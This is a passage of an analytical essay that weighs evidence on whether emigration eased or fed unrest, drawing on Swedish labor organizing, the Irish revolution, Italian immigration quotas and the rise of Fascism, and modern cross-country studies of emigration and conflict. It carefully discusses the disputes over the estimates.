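Even the smaller estimates are large relative to the averages. The table implies that municipalities with 10% more emigrants had about a third more strikers, which is hard to believe as a general rule. Most municipalities were rural and had hardly any union members, so average membership was low and a few new branches could raise it sharply. A direct comparison of municipalities, without using the frosts, gives an effect on membership less than half as large. Karadja and Prawitz suggest that powerful landlords both drove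 people abroad and held unions back, which would hide part of the true effect in that comparison. They may be right, but an error in the frost method would also produce a gap between the two estimates.

The timing fits a slow build-up. In 1890 and 1895, when the movement was tiny, emigration had no measurable effect on membership. From 1900 it did, and the effect kept growing even when emigration fell during the First World War. Karadja and Prawitz suggest that established unions could attract members even without the threat of emigration.

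In 1909, business was slack and the employers' association wanted to cut wages. It locked out thousands of workers to force the unions to accept the cuts, and the union confederation responded with a general strike. Karadja and Prawitz put the number of strikers at 300,000 in their working paper and at about 200,000 in the Swedish summary. The unions lost, but more residents struck in places with more emigration. In most places where people struck, union members outnumbered other strikers.

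The effect on voting appeared while the poorest men still could not vote. Until 1921, the rules excluded men who owed taxes, received poor relief or had not done military service, about a fifth of those otherwise eligible. The left's gains therefore came from relatively secure voters, some of whom may have been better-off people moving towards parties popular with workers.

Municipalities with more emigration also spent more on poor relief in 1918, before ordinary people controlled local spending. Municipalities paid for their own relief, mostly by taxing richer residents, and the richest voters could still cast up to 40 votes each. From 1919, municipalities with up to 1,500 residents could replace their open town meetings, which only about 12% of voters attended, with an elected council. Few did, but those with more emigration did so more often. The data on spending and local government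 came from an earlier study that Pettersson-Lidbom co-wrote.

### Why organizing increased

Karadja and Prawitz favor the explanation suggested by the Ljusne case, that relatives in America made joining a union less risky by giving workers a better outside option. They can't observe this directly, but several findings fit it. Municipalities with strong American ties sent the most emigrants in years when American incomes were furthest ahead of Swedish ones, as they would if people saw America as a real alternative. The same places sent fewer people to other parts of Sweden. An observer on the island of Öland wrote in 1909 that would-be migrants there almost considered America "the only labor market".

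Unions in Stockholm also ran English courses and helped members emigrate, while the Social Democrats' main newspaper reported on American job prospects. After the general strike of 1909 failed, one socialist paper urged workers to leave the country.

Labor scarcity is a rival explanation, and the evidence on it is mixed. Farm day-labourers' pay grew faster between 1860 and 1910 in counties with more emigration, but better bargaining would also raise pay, and the comparison covers only 23 counties. Municipalities with high emigration did not have noticeably fewer people by 1890. They regained about 0.8 residents for each emigrant, mainly because fewer people moved elsewhere in Sweden and partly because women had more children. Local scarcity therefore explains little. National scarcity could still have mattered, but it would have raised wages everywhere, so a comparison between municipalities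 would not show it.

Emigration also shifted work from farming to industry, where unions were concentrated, so by 1910 high-emigration municipalities had fewer farm workers and more industrial ones. Andersson, Karadja and Prawitz (2022), in *Mass Migration and Technological Change*, find greater use of machinery and other capital in the places people left. More industrial jobs would mean more union members even if workers became no bolder. Karadja and Prawitz therefore recalculated membership and strike participation per industrial worker, and emigration still raised both.

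Selection could explain the result only if the emigrants were less sympathetic to the left than those who stayed. Karadja and Prawitz tested the most extreme case, assuming that every emigrant would have stayed out of the labor movement or voted for the right. Under that assumption, the effect on the left's vote fell by about half but remained positive, as did the effect on labor movement membership. Emigrants were much like other Swedes, apart from being younger. Some were labor activists, as Hirschman suggested, and went on to found unions in the United States. Their departure presumably weakened the movement at home, but the estimates already include that loss.

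The remaining explanation is the spread of American ideas. Karadja and Prawitz tested it by examining two other popular movements with strong American connections, the independent Protestant churches and the temperance lodges, many of which belonged to the American-founded Good Templars. Neither movement grew faster where more people had left. The test is indirect, because letters from unionized emigrants could have spread union ideas without drawing readers to temperance. The result therefore counts more against a general spread of American habits than against the spread of union ideas.

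### The dispute over the estimates

In a 2020 comment, Pettersson-Lidbom's main objections are that about 30% of Swedish emigrants are missing from the data and that the controls for weather are too weak.

The figure of 30% is plausible. Karadja and Prawitz combined parish registers with passenger lists, but nobody had digitized the registers for years after 1895, and passengers often gave a home town that was hard to match to a parish. *Home, Sweet Home*, by Ejermo, Enflo, Prawitz and others, checked a similar register. That register records 828,204 emigrants to North America between 1860 and 1920, while the official statistics, which are probably too low themselves, record 1,021,306. It is nearly complete for the peak years but less complete for later years.

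Emigrants missing from the records would bias the estimates only if the gaps varied with frost and nearness to a port. If the records missed 30% everywhere, the estimates would not change, because they depend on proportional differences between places. Suppose that, in the invented example, the records caught only 20 of the 40 extra emigrants. Each emigrant would then appear to produce twice as many union members as in reality. But the 4 extra union members come from the movement's own records, so errors in counting emigrants can't create the link between frost, ports and unions. Such errors can still distort the size of the effect, or hide the fact that something other than emigration caused it. In *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, Karadja and Prawitz (2020) add two tests, which indicate no bias from this source, and argue that Pettersson-Lidbom's reasoning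 contradicts his own test results.

The objection about weather is more fundamental because it concerns that link itself. Sweden's frost readings came from only 32 stations, each covering about 74 municipalities on average. Neighbouring municipalities that shared a station probably also shared landlords, industries and traditions. When Pettersson-Lidbom controlled for differences between station areas and for nonlinear effects of frost, he found no relationship between emigration and politics. Karadja and Prawitz reply that removing all differences between station areas discards most of the usable variation and makes the estimate imprecise. They report that their results hold with more flexible controls for frost, and with different regional controls or none.

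An imprecise estimate near zero doesn't prove that emigration had no effect. But if the result depends on comparing areas around different weather stations, it rests on a few dozen weather histories, and any other difference between those areas could explain it.

Pettersson-Lidbom added objections after the 2020 reply. In the January 2022 version of his comment, he argues that the study should have controlled for migration within Sweden and that its instrument is too weakly related to emigration. If internal migration fell because people went to America instead, as Karadja and Prawitz believe, controlling for it would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. Leaving it out would be a serious flaw only if frost near the ports changed internal migration for some other reason.

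In the version published in a replication journal that year, whose abstract is in Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), Pettersson-Lidbom also disputes how Karadja and Prawitz calculated their margins of error. Municipalities with the same weather are not independent evidence, so treating all 2,358 as independent makes a result look more certain than it is. Karadja and Prawitz had allowed for this in several ways, including a resampling method designed for data with few separate groups. Their finding on elected councils became imprecise, but their main results held, whereas Pettersson-Lidbom's calculations gave different results.

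A statistician who wrote about the dispute in *This one pushes all my buttons* (2021) was uneasy about the weather instrument, the measurement error and the reliance on statistical significance, but did not check the details. These concerns seem justified, at least about the size of the effects, but the evidence for the direction is stronger. The direct comparison, which needs no frost data, also shows more labor organizing where more people left. It can't prove that emigration was the cause, but it doesn't support the safety-valve idea that emigration kept workers quiet. If Pettersson-Lidbom is right, emigration had no detectable effect on local politics, which wouldn't support that idea either. Emigration most likely strengthened the Swedish labor movement, but by less than the table suggests.

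### Norway, Denmark and the vote

Norway lost a larger share of its people than Sweden did, and Denmark a smaller share, but there is much less evidence on their politics. Letters and prepaid tickets encouraged emigration from these countries too. Karadja and Prawitz cite figures of up to 1.8 million letters a year from the United States to Denmark, and prepaid tickets for 40% of Norwegian travellers. They also cite research finding that emigrants from Norwegian towns tended to have poorer earning prospects than those who stayed, while the pattern in the countryside is unclear. Norwegian and Danish workers therefore plausibly had the same option to leave as Swedish workers, but no evidence comparable to the Swedish municipal data shows whether they used it to build unions.

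Karadja and Prawitz compare 29 mostly rich countries and find that those with more emigrants in the United States in 1910 had higher union membership in 2000. Italy, Germany, Ireland and Sweden rank high on both, and Spain, France and Poland rank low. The pattern holds after controlling for income and schooling, but Karadja and Prawitz don't claim that emigration caused it, and the two measurements are 90 years apart, with two world wars in between.

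Moses extends the argument from unions to democracy, giving several reasons why emigration might encourage it. Departures make labor scarcer and more expensive relative to land and capital, which shifts power towards workers. If the country also grows richer, it may develop an independent working or middle class, and such countries more often become and remain democratic. People's ability to leave may also put pressure on rulers. His examples include the early United States, whose founders claimed that Europeans had a natural right to give up their king and become citizens of a republic.

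Moses also suggests that emigration could hinder democratization, because money sent home might support small, isolated pockets of prosperity and so prevent the growth of classes able to challenge a corrupt government. He wrote that nobody knew whether emigration helped or hindered democratization. Of the ten countries that sent the most emigrants in 2005, the American organization Freedom House rated four as free and six as partly free or not free.

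Hirschman noticed that mass emigration overlapped with the widening of the vote, but that doesn't settle the question either, because European countries were also industrializing and teaching more people to read. Within Scandinavia, the timing doesn't fit a simple link. Denmark gave most men over thirty the vote in 1849, before large numbers of Danes emigrated. Norway adopted universal male suffrage in 1898 and Sweden in 1909. France, which sent few people overseas, had it in 1848. Emigration may have helped reformers in Sweden and Norway, but there are too few countries to compare to be sure.

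### Organized protest and instability

The Swedish results, with more union members, strikers and socialist voters, might have alarmed a government that hoped emigration would bring quiet. Whether they amount to instability depends on the definition. A union strike has leaders, demands and a way to end, which riots often lack, and an attempt to overthrow the government leaves no room for compromise. Karadja and Prawitz measured only organized protest and have no data on riots or political violence, so they can't say whether emigration made these more or less common.

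The labor activity that followed in Sweden looks more like bargaining than political breakdown. In an official count of 748 strikes between 1863 and 1902, workers won concessions in 47%, compromised in 32% and lost in 20%. Higher voter turnout also means that more people were seeking influence by legal means. The Social Democrats joined a government for the first time in 1917, and two years later a coalition of Liberals and Social Democrats introduced universal suffrage and the eight-hour day. From 1938 the union confederation negotiated pay and benefits with employers without government intervention.

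Swedish elites had also been looking for concessions that would keep people at home. Landowners feared a shortage of farm workers, and others feared losing future conscripts. In 1882 most county governors told the central government that emigration was bad for the country and proposed making it harder and helping landless farmers buy small plots. In a parliamentary debate in 1904, the minister of agriculture openly discussed whether the plots should be too small to live on, so that their owners would still have to work for others. A public commission reported in 21 volumes in 1913 and recommended reforms rather than restrictions on leaving, which is close to what Turgot had predicted.

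Fear of unrest probably also played a part. Karadja and Prawitz draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that elites facing a threat of revolt change the political rules because nobody would trust a promise of better treatment. On that account, organized protest can be compatible with stability. The strikers of 1909 lost, but a movement that could call hundreds of thousands of people out of work gave the government a reason to reform and someone to negotiate with. By the time universal suffrage arrived, the war had cut emigration sharply, so the pressure came more from unions that emigration had helped to build than from the threat of leaving.

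The bargain depended on Swedish landowners and manufacturers needing workers. Karadja and Prawitz doubt that modern autocrats who live on oil or mineral revenue would respond as readily, since they don't need much of the labor force. Employers who can replace their staff with AI may have as little reason to make concessions.

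## Did unrest follow when emigration was cut off in Ireland and Italy?

The Swedish evidence comes from decades when almost anyone who could raise the fare could leave. Workers displaced by AI may be more like the Irish after 1914 or the Italians after 1921, who had counted on emigration for a generation or more and then lost much of that option within a few years. If emigration had been limiting unrest, unrest should have grown once people had to stay. Violent upheaval did follow in Ireland, and the Fascists took power in Italy. But the First World War both cut off Irish emigration and transformed Irish politics, and Italy was still recovering from the war when the United States restricted immigration.

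### Revolt while people could still leave

Ireland's most serious rural unrest of the late nineteenth century began while emigration was open. After harvests failed and farm prices fell in the late 1870s, tenants organized to resist eviction, bring down rents and eventually take over the land, a campaign historians call the Land War. The table gives rounded official figures for emigrants and for agrarian offences recorded by the police, which ranged from threatening letters to murder.

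| Year | Emigrants | Agrarian offences |
|---|---|---|
| 1878 | 41,000 | 300 |
| 1879 | 47,000 | 860 |
| 1880 | 96,000 | 2,590 |
| 1881 | 78,000 | 4,440 |
| 1882 | 89,000 | 3,430 |
| 1883 | 109,000 | 870 |

Emigration doubled in 1880 and recorded offences tripled, most likely because the same hardship drove both. A tenant who could not pay the rent could defy the landlord or emigrate. Emigration may still have reduced unrest, since there might have been more if the emigrants had stayed, but tens of thousands of extra departures were not enough to keep the countryside calm.

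The last row seems to fit the safety-valve idea better, because emigration peaked in 1883 and offences fell by three-quarters. But by then Parliament had let courts fix fair rents, cancelled many tenants' arrears and given the police wider powers, and any of these could explain the fall.

Emigrants also paid for agitation at home. Irish Americans sent the tenants' movement much of its money, and a generation later they helped fund the Easter Rising, the 1916 republican rebellion in Dublin. According to *Irish consequences of the Great War* (Fitzpatrick, 2015), the rebel leaders misled these backers by promising not to act without extensive German military support. Emigration may take discontented people off the streets but leave them able to fund unrest from abroad, where their home government cannot arrest them.

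### How far Ireland's outlet closed

From August 1914 the war disrupted passenger shipping, submarines made the crossing dangerous, and employers in the United States and most other destinations wanted fewer immigrants. Fitzpatrick reports that recorded emigration fell by 83%, from 123,341 in 1910–13 to 21,052 in 1915–18. The yearly figures below come from *Ongoing research*, a blog post on the emigrants of the revolutionary period, and those for 1915–18 add up to the same official total. The third column compares each year with the 1904–13 average of 31,732.

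| Year | Emigrants | Share of pre-war average | Politics and unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 29,344 | 92% | Ulster unionists pledge to resist Irish self-government |
| 1913 | 30,967 | 98% | Rival private armies form; employers lock out Dublin workers |
| 1914 | 20,314 | 64% | War begins; Parliament passes and suspends self-government |
| 1915 | 10,659 | 34% | Separatist groups remain weak |
| 1916 | 7,302 | 23% | Easter Rising; the army executes its leaders |
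| 1917 | 2,111 | 7% | Trade unions grow quickly |
| 1918 | 980 | 3% | Threat of conscription; separatists win the election |
| 1919 | 2,975 | 9% | Guerrilla war begins |
| 1920 | 15,531 | 49% | Guerrilla war escalates |
| 1921 | 13,635 | 43% | Truce and treaty with Britain |
| 1922 | 19,500 | 61% | Civil war over the treaty |
| 1923 | 29,570 | 93% | Civil war ends in May |

The closure reduced emigration more among men than among women. The number of men leaving fell 89%, from about 16,400 in 1913 to about 1,700 in 1916, while the number of women leaving fell 62%.

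Revolution in Ireland followed several years in which few people could leave, as we would expect if emigration had been a safety valve, but the details fit less well. In 1913 and 1914, while emigration was still near its usual level, Ulster unionists and Irish nationalists each raised a private army. The nationalist one had about 190,000 members by September 1914. In 1915, with emigration at a third of its usual level, most radical nationalist groups were less active than before the war. The guerrilla war was at its worst in 1920 and 1921, when emigration had recovered to almost half its usual level.

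### A surplus of young men?

Some historians argue that young men who would otherwise have gone to America filled the revolutionary ranks. Fitzpatrick applies this argument to the west of Ireland, describing "a restive surplus of under-employed westerners". He estimates that about 100,000 more people would have left between 1915 and 1918 if there had been no war.

About half of them would have been men, so the closure kept roughly 50,000 men at home. During the war, more than 200,000 Irishmen, about four times as many, served in the armed forces, and British munition factories hired at least 34,000 Irish workers. Fitzpatrick finds that the stoppage of emigration eventually kept more people at home than enlistment took away only in Connacht, the western province, and along the Atlantic coast.

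The war also created work. Because imports were scarce, the prices Irish farmers received in Britain for wheat, butter and pork more than doubled between 1913 and 1918, and farmers increased the area under cultivation by 39%. Ploughmen became hard to find, except in districts with many farmers' sons who could not emigrate. Unemployment among insured building workers fell from 7.0% in June 1914 to 4.9% at the end of 1917, and it halved in engineering, although Dublin remained badly off. The labor surplus therefore shrank in most of Ireland during the war, even though almost nobody could emigrate.

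Labor protest rose as the surplus shrank. In 1913–14 Dublin employers crushed a militant union by hiring replacements, who were easy to find while many people were out of work. By 1917–18 replacements were scarce, and union membership and strikes spread to almost every trade. In 1918–20 farm workers joined unions for the first time since the 1870s. Then farm prices collapsed, and the number of people registered at labor exchanges rose from 58,000 at the end of 1920 to 113,000 a year later. Farm workers and smallholders found it harder to organize, and Fitzpatrick thinks class mattered less in the civil war than in the earlier fighting against Britain. This fits the Swedish finding that workers organize when employers cannot easily do without them.

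The case that a surplus of young men fed the unrest is strongest for 1919. Emigration had hardly resumed, and by the end of that year about 135,000 people who would normally have left since 1915 were still in Ireland. More than 100,000 servicemen were coming home as war industries closed. By the end of February 1919, 94,000 people were drawing an emergency unemployment payment, and in November 46% of returned veterans were receiving it. The guerrilla war began that year, so idle young men may well have added to the rebels' numbers. But veterans joined forces on all sides, and a guerrilla campaign does not need many fighters. By Fitzpatrick's reckoning, the Irish Volunteers who fought in the Easter Rising numbered less than a hundredth of the force available in August 1914. About 200 members of a smaller workers' militia fought beside them.

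### Comparing Irish counties

Karadja and Prawitz compared more than 2,000 Swedish municipalities. For Ireland, nobody seems to have published even a county-level test of whether places where the war kept more would-be emigrants at home later had more rebels.

The geographic evidence is mixed. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Sinn Féin, the separatist party, was strongest in north Connacht and the midlands, while the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought the guerrilla war, was strongest in the southern province of Munster. Support for Sinn Féin therefore roughly matches the area where the closure mattered most. IRA strength matches it less well, although Munster also has an Atlantic coast with a long history of emigration. Ulster fits the pattern badly. It supplied 40% of all Irish emigrants in 1913, but heavy enlistment and war work made labor scarce in much of the province, and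 many of its people were unionists who opposed the rebellion.

The closest thing to a statistical test is *The Deep Roots of Rebellion* (Narciso and Severgnini, 2016), which matches 709 people who received pensions or medals for fighting in 1916–21 to their entries in the 1911 census. Rebels were more likely than other adults to be young, male, Catholic and literate, and to come from large households. They were less likely to work in agriculture and more likely to work in manufacturing. That doesn't look much like a rebellion of idle farmers' sons, though the difference in occupations may partly reflect where people lived, since many rebels came from Dublin.

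Narciso and Severgnini mainly find that people born in counties where the potato harvest had failed worst in 1846, during the Famine, were more likely to rebel two generations later. They also found a positive relationship between a county's emigration in 1851–52 and later rebellion, but it was weak enough to be due to chance. In the published version, Narciso and Severgnini (2022) support the Famine result with an instrumental variable, the wind direction that carried the potato blight. None of this tests the effect of the 1914 closure, because emigration in the 1850s is a poor guide to how many people the war kept at home.

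A better test would estimate how many people would have left each county after 1914 if emigration had not been cut off, subtract those who left or enlisted, and compare the result with IRA membership in 1921. RTÉ's map gives IRA membership by county as a share of the male population. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because there are only 32 counties and the western ones also had the worst land and bitter memories of the Famine.

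### Executions and conscription

Political events explain the timing of the Irish revolution better than emigration does. Fitzpatrick argues that the outbreak of war at first brought nationalists and unionists closer to the British government. Only about a tenth of the nationalist volunteers broke with their leader, John Redmond, when he urged them to fight overseas. A small secret group organized the Easter Rising, and Fitzpatrick attributes it to their frustration that the public had not turned against Britain.

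The British response turned many people against the government. General Maxwell, who took charge under martial law, had the leaders executed and interned large numbers of suspected radicals, many of whom had taken no part. When Britain threatened to conscript Irishmen in 1918, it united nationalists who had been divided. Fitzpatrick writes that this caused alienation on a scale not seen since the 1880s, the decade of the Land War. Britain never imposed conscription, but Sinn Féin won most Irish seats in that year's election and refused to sit in London.

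The cutoff in emigration may have made the conscription crisis worse. In peacetime, a young man who did not want to serve could have taken a ship to New York. In 1918 fewer than a thousand people left the country, so resistance was the main alternative to the army. This is an inference from Hirschman's argument about exit and voice, and there is no direct evidence for it. If it is right, the cutoff made people angrier about a threat from the government but did not cause their anger.

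Fitzpatrick also considers how Ireland would have fared without the war. More people would have emigrated from the west, which might have reduced rural unrest, but farmers would have missed the boom in prices and unemployment in towns would have been higher. He thinks armed conflict over self-government would probably have broken out anyway, perhaps as early as 1914, though he warns that no single version of this alternative history is defensible. This still counts against the idea that emigration was keeping Ireland peaceful, since he describes the country as close to civil war before emigration was cut off.

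### The American quotas

Congress closed Italy's outlet for emigration by changing U.S. immigration law. The Emergency Quota Act of May 1921 limited yearly immigration from each European country to 3% of the number of people born there who were living in the United States in 1910. The Immigration Act of 1924 cut the rate to 2% and moved the base year back to 1890, before most Italians had arrived. Lawmakers chose the earlier year to keep out southern and eastern Europeans.

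The number of Italians entering the United States fell by 85% between 1920 and 1921, according to *The Economic Effects of Immigration Restriction Policies* (Coluccia and Spadavecchia, 2020). Under the quotas listed in History Matters' *Who Was Shut Out?*, Italy received 3,845 places a year after 1924. About 200,000 Italians a year had entered in the first decade of the century. The new Irish Free State received 28,567 places, close to the number who had left the whole of Ireland each year before the war, so the quotas restricted the Irish far less than the Italians.

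### Two kinds of Italian district

Coluccia and Spadavecchia studied what happened to the people who could no longer leave. They compared districts where similar shares of the population had emigrated, but to different countries. Emigrants tended to follow relatives and neighbours, so most of those from some districts went to the United States, while most from others went to Argentina, Brazil or France. The quotas had a much larger effect on the districts whose emigrants had mostly gone to the United States.

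They measured each district's exposure to the quotas in this way:

exposure = emigrants to the United States, 1890–1924 ÷ population in 1880

A district's exposure equals its emigration rate multiplied by the share of its emigrants who chose the United States. Suppose two districts of 100,000 people each lost 20,000 emigrants. If 16,000 from one district and 2,000 from the other went to the United States, their exposures are 16% and 2%. Coluccia and Spadavecchia compared how more and less exposed districts changed after 1924, holding the overall emigration rate constant.

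The evidence comes from Italian censuses from 1901 to 1936 and about 2.7 million records of Italians who landed at Ellis Island, the main American immigration station. Of those records, 1.6 million were traced to a home town. After the quotas, districts more exposed to them grew faster in population and gained manufacturing workers, while farm employment barely changed. Manufacturers installed fewer engines than they otherwise would have, and the shortfall was largest for electric motors, the most advanced labor-saving machinery of the time. A 1% increase in exposure was associated with about 0.6% more workers per unit of machinery. Textiles and construction hired the most people and reduced their investment in machinery the most, while chemicals and metalworking changed less.

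Coluccia and Spadavecchia favor the explanation that a larger supply of workers made labor cheaper, so factory owners had less reason to buy machines. Andersson and colleagues found the reverse process in Sweden, where emigration encouraged mechanization. Coluccia and Spadavecchia's results hold when they look only at the South, control for war deaths or literacy, or use two different instrumental variables. They found no sign that people emigrated to other countries instead or moved elsewhere in Italy in large enough numbers to matter.

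The findings on machinery are less certain than those on population, because the manufacturing censuses counted engines only by province and the researchers estimated the district figures from the number of workers in each industry. They had no local wage data, so they could not check whether pay fell. Total employment hardly changed even though the population grew, so some of the people who stayed may not have found work.

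The quotas left more workers in the places where emigration was cut off, which any argument that closure causes unrest must first show. But factory owners hired some of those workers because they could use unskilled labor in place of machinery. Workers displaced by AI, by contrast, would be looking for jobs just as machines were becoming cheaper.

Cutting off emigration may also have made these regions poorer over time. Hoi (2025), in *Paving Over Streets of Gold*, simulated migration from southern and eastern Europe without the quotas and estimated that the quotas had cut income per head by 10.6% by 1938. Hoi thinks returning emigrants brought back savings and skills that helped local industry. Fontana and colleagues found that Italian towns with more emigration ended up poorer, but most of that gap opened after the 1930s, so both results could be right. Such a slow loss cannot explain what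 happened in Italy in 1921 and 1922.

### Strikes came before the quotas

Unrest in Italy had already peaked by May 1921, but it should have risen after that if the quotas had caused it. The table gives rounded figures from Italy's official statistics for all emigration and for strikes in industry.

| Year | Emigrants | Industrial strikes | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | 28,000 | 300 | War ends |
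| 1919 | 253,000 | 1,660 | Socialists become the largest party |
| 1920 | 615,000 | 1,880 | Workers occupy factories |
| 1921 | 201,000 | 1,050 | Fascists enter parliament; first quota law |
| 1922 | 281,000 | 550 | Mussolini takes power in October |
| 1923 | 390,000 | 200 | First full year of Fascist government |

In Italy, strikes and emigration rose together until 1920 and fell together in 1921. Both had also risen over the preceding decades. Emigration grew from 5 per thousand residents in 1880 to 25 in 1913, according to Coluccia and Spadavecchia, and officially recorded strikes grew from about a hundred a year or fewer in the 1880s to about a thousand in a typical year after 1900. Part of the increase in strikes came from a more tolerant government and a growing industrial workforce.

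These counts miss a good deal of protest. *Labor conflicts in Italy before the rise of fascism, 1881–1923* (2010), a quantitative study of the official records, explains that the government counted only strikes over pay and conditions, not political ones. It also cites the scholar Foa's view that migration, crime and massacres may be better measures of social strain in those years. On that view, emigration was a symptom of discontent, and we should expect it to rise in bad times along with other kinds of protest.

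The steep fall in strikes after 1920 doesn't mean that workers were content. The Fascist government boasted that strikes had fallen from 680 to 156 in its first year. In *The fascisti exposed*, Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist member of parliament whom Fascists murdered in 1924, attributed this partly to beatings and the end of free organization. He also blamed the economic slump, noting that the number of strikers had fallen sharply in Britain too, where there was no Fascism. Like Foa, he counted emigration as a sign of distress, adding an estimated 340,000 net emigrants to the 261,000 officially unemployed to show that the economy was doing worse than the government admitted.

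### Did the closure help the Fascists?

The timing and geography are hard to reconcile with the claim that the American quotas brought Fascism to power. Fascist squads were already attacking union halls and Socialist councils in the autumn of 1920, when emigration was at its highest since the war. The Fascists won their first seats in parliament on 15 May 1921, four days before President Harding signed the Emergency Quota Act. The squads were strongest in the Po Valley and Tuscany, while the quotas mainly affected the South.

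Northern Italians could still emigrate to France. *The Fascist State and Italian Emigration*, a chapter in a history of immigrant workers in France, reports that average annual Italian emigration to France rose from 57,262 in 1901–10 to 101,609 in 1921–30. But Germany, Switzerland and Austria took far fewer Italians than before. Judging by France's share of the total, Italian emigration within Europe fell from about 250,000 a year to about 136,000 over the same period. France was not much of a substitute for the United States for southerners, who made up only 10.6% of Italian emigrants to European countries in 1925.

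Italy's strikes of 1919 and 1920 followed both a world war and an earlier closure of emigration. A defender of the safety valve could point to the closure, since emigration had fallen from more than 870,000 in 1913 to 28,000 in 1918, and few Italians had been able to leave for four years. But Italy had also mobilized about five million men and lost more than half a million. Prices had soared, and soldiers came home to a government that had promised them land. As in Ireland, the war took far more young men away than the closure kept at home.

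The best statistical explanation of Fascism's rise also starts with the war. Acemoglu, De Feo and colleagues (2023), in *War, Socialism, and the Rise of Fascism*, compared municipalities by how many local men had died in it, a number unrelated to their prewar politics, economy or society. Where more had died, the Socialists, who had opposed the war, won more votes in 1919. Places that moved towards the Socialists for this reason later had more Fascist branches, more Fascist violence and a larger Fascist vote share in 1924. The extra Fascist votes came from other right-wing parties. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that conservative voters rallied to the Fascists out of fear of socialism, and that landowners played an important part.

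Emigration could still have played a part. If it had been drawing off potential Socialists, the wartime closure would have left more of them at home in 1919, and a larger Socialist vote would have provoked a stronger reaction. The pre-war study that Hirschman cited gives this some support, since it found fewer Socialist votes where emigration was higher, but the Swedish evidence points the other way. Researchers could check by adding each municipality's pre-war emigration to the comparison of war deaths. The 1924 vote would be a poor test of the American quotas' effect, though, because the Fascists used violence and a rigged electoral law to win it.

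Italian elites believed that emigration was a safety valve for unrest. In 1922 the Chamber of Commerce in Padua wanted emigration to "eliminate germs of social discontent", provided that the state controlled it. The state's emigration office let French employers recruit mainly in areas of high unemployment, and it stopped workers from leaving for south-western France when Italian farmers complained. Once the Fascists were in power, many socialists and communists fled to France. Hirschman thought it obvious that losing opponents in this way strengthens a dictatorship in the short run. From 1927 Mussolini's government discouraged emigration, which suggests that it trusted the police to keep order without that outlet.

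### Separating the closure from the war

Germany suggests that the war could cause serious unrest without any change in emigration. German net emigration was already close to zero by 1910, yet the country had a revolution in 1918. Sweden fits the idea of emigration as a safety valve better. It was neutral but lost most of its emigration during the war, and crowds rioted over food in 1917. However, food had become scarce and expensive, which may be enough to explain the riots.

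Neither Ireland nor Italy is a clean test, which would require emigration to stop in peacetime while people remained free to protest. Irish emigration stopped because of a war, and by the time the quotas had fully taken hold in Italy, a dictatorship was suppressing strikes and opposition parties. The Italian districts therefore provide good evidence that cutting off emigration leaves more workers at home, but almost none about what those workers would have done if they had been free to organize.

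The dates are still enough to reject the strongest claims. The Land War, the private armies of 1913 and the Italian strikes of 1920 all happened while people could still emigrate. Cutting off emigration did not quickly lead to revolt in Ireland in 1915, or to more strikes in Italy after 1921. The dates do not rule out a weaker claim, that cutting off emigration adds recruits to a conflict that has begun for other reasons. The west of Ireland in 1919 is the most likely example, but without a comparison between counties nobody can say whether it added a few hundred rebels or many thousands.

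## Does emigration calm politics in modern states?

The First World War makes the evidence from Ireland and Italy hard to interpret, but since the 1980s better records have let researchers study emigration in more ordinary times. Unrest can mean armed conflict, protest against rulers, or votes for anti-establishment parties, and these may not rise and fall together. A region whose young men leave may have fewer guerrillas but more voters who resent the government for letting the region decline.

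### Armed conflict

*Emigration as a Pacifying Force* (Preotu, 2016) covers 117 developing countries from 1985 to 2010, in five-year periods. A country counted as in conflict if fighting between its government and an armed group had killed at least 25 people, which happened in about 27% of cases. The emigration rate, which averaged 1.9%, was the number of a country's emigrants aged 25 or over living in 20 rich countries, divided by the country's population.

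Comparing countries directly would mislead because wars drive people out, so a country at war may have many emigrants even if emigration reduces conflict. Preotu therefore used an instrumental variable based on conditions in rich destination countries. It predicts emigration from their income per head, population and strictness of immigration rules, giving more weight to destinations that are nearby or share a border, language or colonial past with the home country. For example, a boom in France improves Algerians' chances of leaving more than Bolivians'. If the risk of conflict then falls further below its usual level in Algeria than in Bolivia, emigration is a plausible reason. A French boom could also affect Algeria through trade, aid, investment or money sent home, so Preotu controlled for these.

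The estimated effect is large. When the emigration rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, a typical change within one country, the chance of conflict in the next five years fell from 26.8% to 18.3%. The average emigration rate more than doubled between 1985 and 2005, from 1.3% to 2.8%. Preotu calculates that if the rate had stayed at its 1985 level, the chance of conflict in 2010 would have been 31.6% instead of 19.3%.

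The size of this effect is very uncertain. Given Preotu's margin of error, the 8.5-point fall could have been anywhere between about 1 and 16 points. The instrument barely meets the usual rule of thumb for strength, and several other versions of it gave results that could be due to chance. Most rich countries hold a census only every ten years, so much of the emigration data is interpolated. When Preotu used only Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which hold a census every five years, the effect was still negative but no longer statistically significant.

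Preotu also checked whether the instrument works through emigration. Better opportunities abroad were followed by less conflict where governments let people leave freely, but Preotu found no such pattern where governments restricted exit. We would expect this difference if emigration was the cause, but the estimate for countries that restricted exit is so imprecise that it doesn't rule out an equally large effect there.

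The calming effect appears only in conflicts that killed fewer than 1,000 people. Preotu suggests that larger wars depend more on weapons than on the number of fighters. In a smaller dataset ending in 2000, emigration reduced general strikes but had no detectable effect on riots, revolutions or anti-government demonstrations. So even if the main result is right, it provides little evidence about whether emigration prevents crowds from gathering in a capital city.

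Preotu explains the result partly by the loss of potential fighters, and finds that men's emigration reduced conflict while women's increased it. This part of the study is weak. The instrument could not separate men's departures from women's, so Preotu used earlier emigration rates instead. The two estimated effects are almost exactly equal and opposite, which implies that conflict would not change if equal numbers of men and women left. This is hard to reconcile with the main result that emigration reduced conflict, because about half of the emigrants in the data were women.

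Preotu also cites Ware's 2005 study of the Pacific, which found that emigration eased tensions in Polynesia, while violence and coups were more common in Melanesia, where few people could leave. The regions differ in many other ways, but the comparison fits the idea that emigration reduces small conflicts, at least for a few years. Preotu's estimates of the effect after ten or fifteen years could have been due to chance.

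### When rulers choose who leaves

Dictatorships often decide who may emigrate. *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023) reports that about 82% of autocracies let some citizens emigrate but not others. Many require citizens to apply for an exit visa before leaving.

Michel and colleagues argue that rulers can use these permits as a "targeted safety valve" by letting opponents leave while keeping doctors and engineers at home. This is cheaper than imprisoning opponents or buying their support. It also helps dictators identify discontented people, who otherwise hide their discontent but reveal it when they apply to leave.

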